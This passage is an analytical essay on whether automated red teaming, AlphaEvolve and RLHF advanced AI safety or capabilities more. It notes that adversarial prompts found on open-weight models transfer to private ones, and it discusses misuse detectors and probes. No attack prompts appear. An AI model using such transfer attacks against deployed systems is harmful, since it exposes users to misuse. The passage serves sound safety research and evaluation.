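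Red teaming may help attackers before it helps developers. Prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues developed against one model worked on others about half as often, on average, as on the original. Prompts developed against Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time. An attacker could therefore run the search on a model with public weights and use the results against a private one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that people could also misuse their method, but expect that studying attacks will lead to better defences. If, for example, attackers copy a published method within a month and developers need six months to train against it, the effect on safety is negative for five months, but may be positive for years afterwards.

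Better safeguards can also lead companies to release more capable models sooner. A cheap and reliable misuse detector might give a company the confidence to release a model it would otherwise have held back. If the detector stops nearly all serious misuse, the public gets a useful model at little extra risk, but if it gives a false sense of security, it has made things worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika take this objection seriously, but they pointed out in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety effort, so false confidence was not yet the main problem.

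Automation could change the balance again. Kramár and colleagues see AlphaEvolve's results as early evidence that AI can automate some safety research. They think AlphaEvolve suits problems where progress can be measured with one number or a few. Many capabilities problems are like this, such as making a kernel faster or a classifier more accurate. Some of the hardest safety problems are not. For example, nobody knows how to score whether a model is honest when it has a reason to deceive. Systems like AlphaEvolve might therefore help capabilities more, though that advantage could shrink or reverse if researchers found good measures of honesty.

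### The similar dispute over RLHF

As with open-endedness, people dispute whether *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has helped safety more than capabilities. RLHF trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on it, and it later helped turn language models into popular products.

Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, defended the work in his 2023 essay. He argued that RLHF was the simplest plausible way to make a model do what people want, and that researchers needed to get it working before they could study the harder problems. He thought its effect on capabilities was small, because imitating good human answers worked nearly as well and other developers would have adopted RLHF before long. He also thought that holding back such methods would lead people to underestimate their models for a while,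 and that progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

Christiano's critics put more weight on ChatGPT, which attracted money and competitors to the whole industry. The measurements don't settle the dispute. Davidson and colleagues' estimates for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, range from no gain to an enormous one, depending on the benchmark. Ren and colleagues found that human preference for a model's answers mostly tracks its general capabilities, which supports the critics' view that "alignment" of this kind is hard to separate from making a model more useful. But that finding doesn't show how RLHF affected later research.

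Christiano's argument about replacement also weakens his own case, because if other developers would soon have adopted RLHF, they would have brought its safety benefits too. A defender who claims a large benefit and a small harm has to explain why the safety work was harder to replace than the capabilities work. Christiano reasonably answers that companies had a commercial reason to make models helpful but less reason to study where the method would fail. Open-endedness researchers could say the same about Rainbow Teaming. They would have a weaker case for the Gemini probe, because the team's own engineers did replace AlphaEvolve's work.

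RLHF is one method with known inventors, and most large developers have used it in their main products, yet people who know it well still disagree about whether its effect was good or bad. We should expect a clear verdict on open-endedness even less, because it is a collection of methods with unclear boundaries, and most of its effects on frontier systems are smaller and less well documented.

### Numbers that researchers could get now

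Researchers can already measure how individual methods affect safety and capabilities. In one small model from 2023, Rainbow Teaming's safety training cut the success of a repeated attack by 53 percentage points and lowered the general knowledge score by 0.7 points. Other groups could repeat the test on current models and add the missing comparison with prompts from a simpler search. They could also train models on the method's trivia questions to see whether it raises capabilities when used for that purpose.

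Meta could measure what Rainbow Teaming contributed to a real product. It would train two versions of a model, one with Rainbow Teaming prompts and one with the same number of prompts from its other sources, then compare how often each gives unsafe answers. The two versions would need to refuse harmless requests equally often, because a model that refuses everything never gives an unsafe answer. Meta already has the tests for this, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports both rates.

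Google could publish the share of AlphaEvolve's computing that goes to safety work. This would measure effort rather than results, since a 5% share could produce more or less than 5% of the benefit. A share close to zero would still be informative, because a tool that is barely used for safety can't be helping it much directly.

Comparing one danger with the safeguard against it is also easier than adding up everything on each side. For cyberattacks with Gemini, the faster kernel brought the model's general abilities forward by perhaps 1.6 days, and by less if engineers would soon have found a similar improvement. The probe brought the safeguard forward only by whatever time AlphaEvolve saved the team, because the hand-designed version was just as good. Safety came out slightly ahead on this pair if AlphaEvolve saved them a week, but capabilities did if the overhead of running it used up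 the time it saved. Kramár and colleagues could probably say which is closer to the truth.
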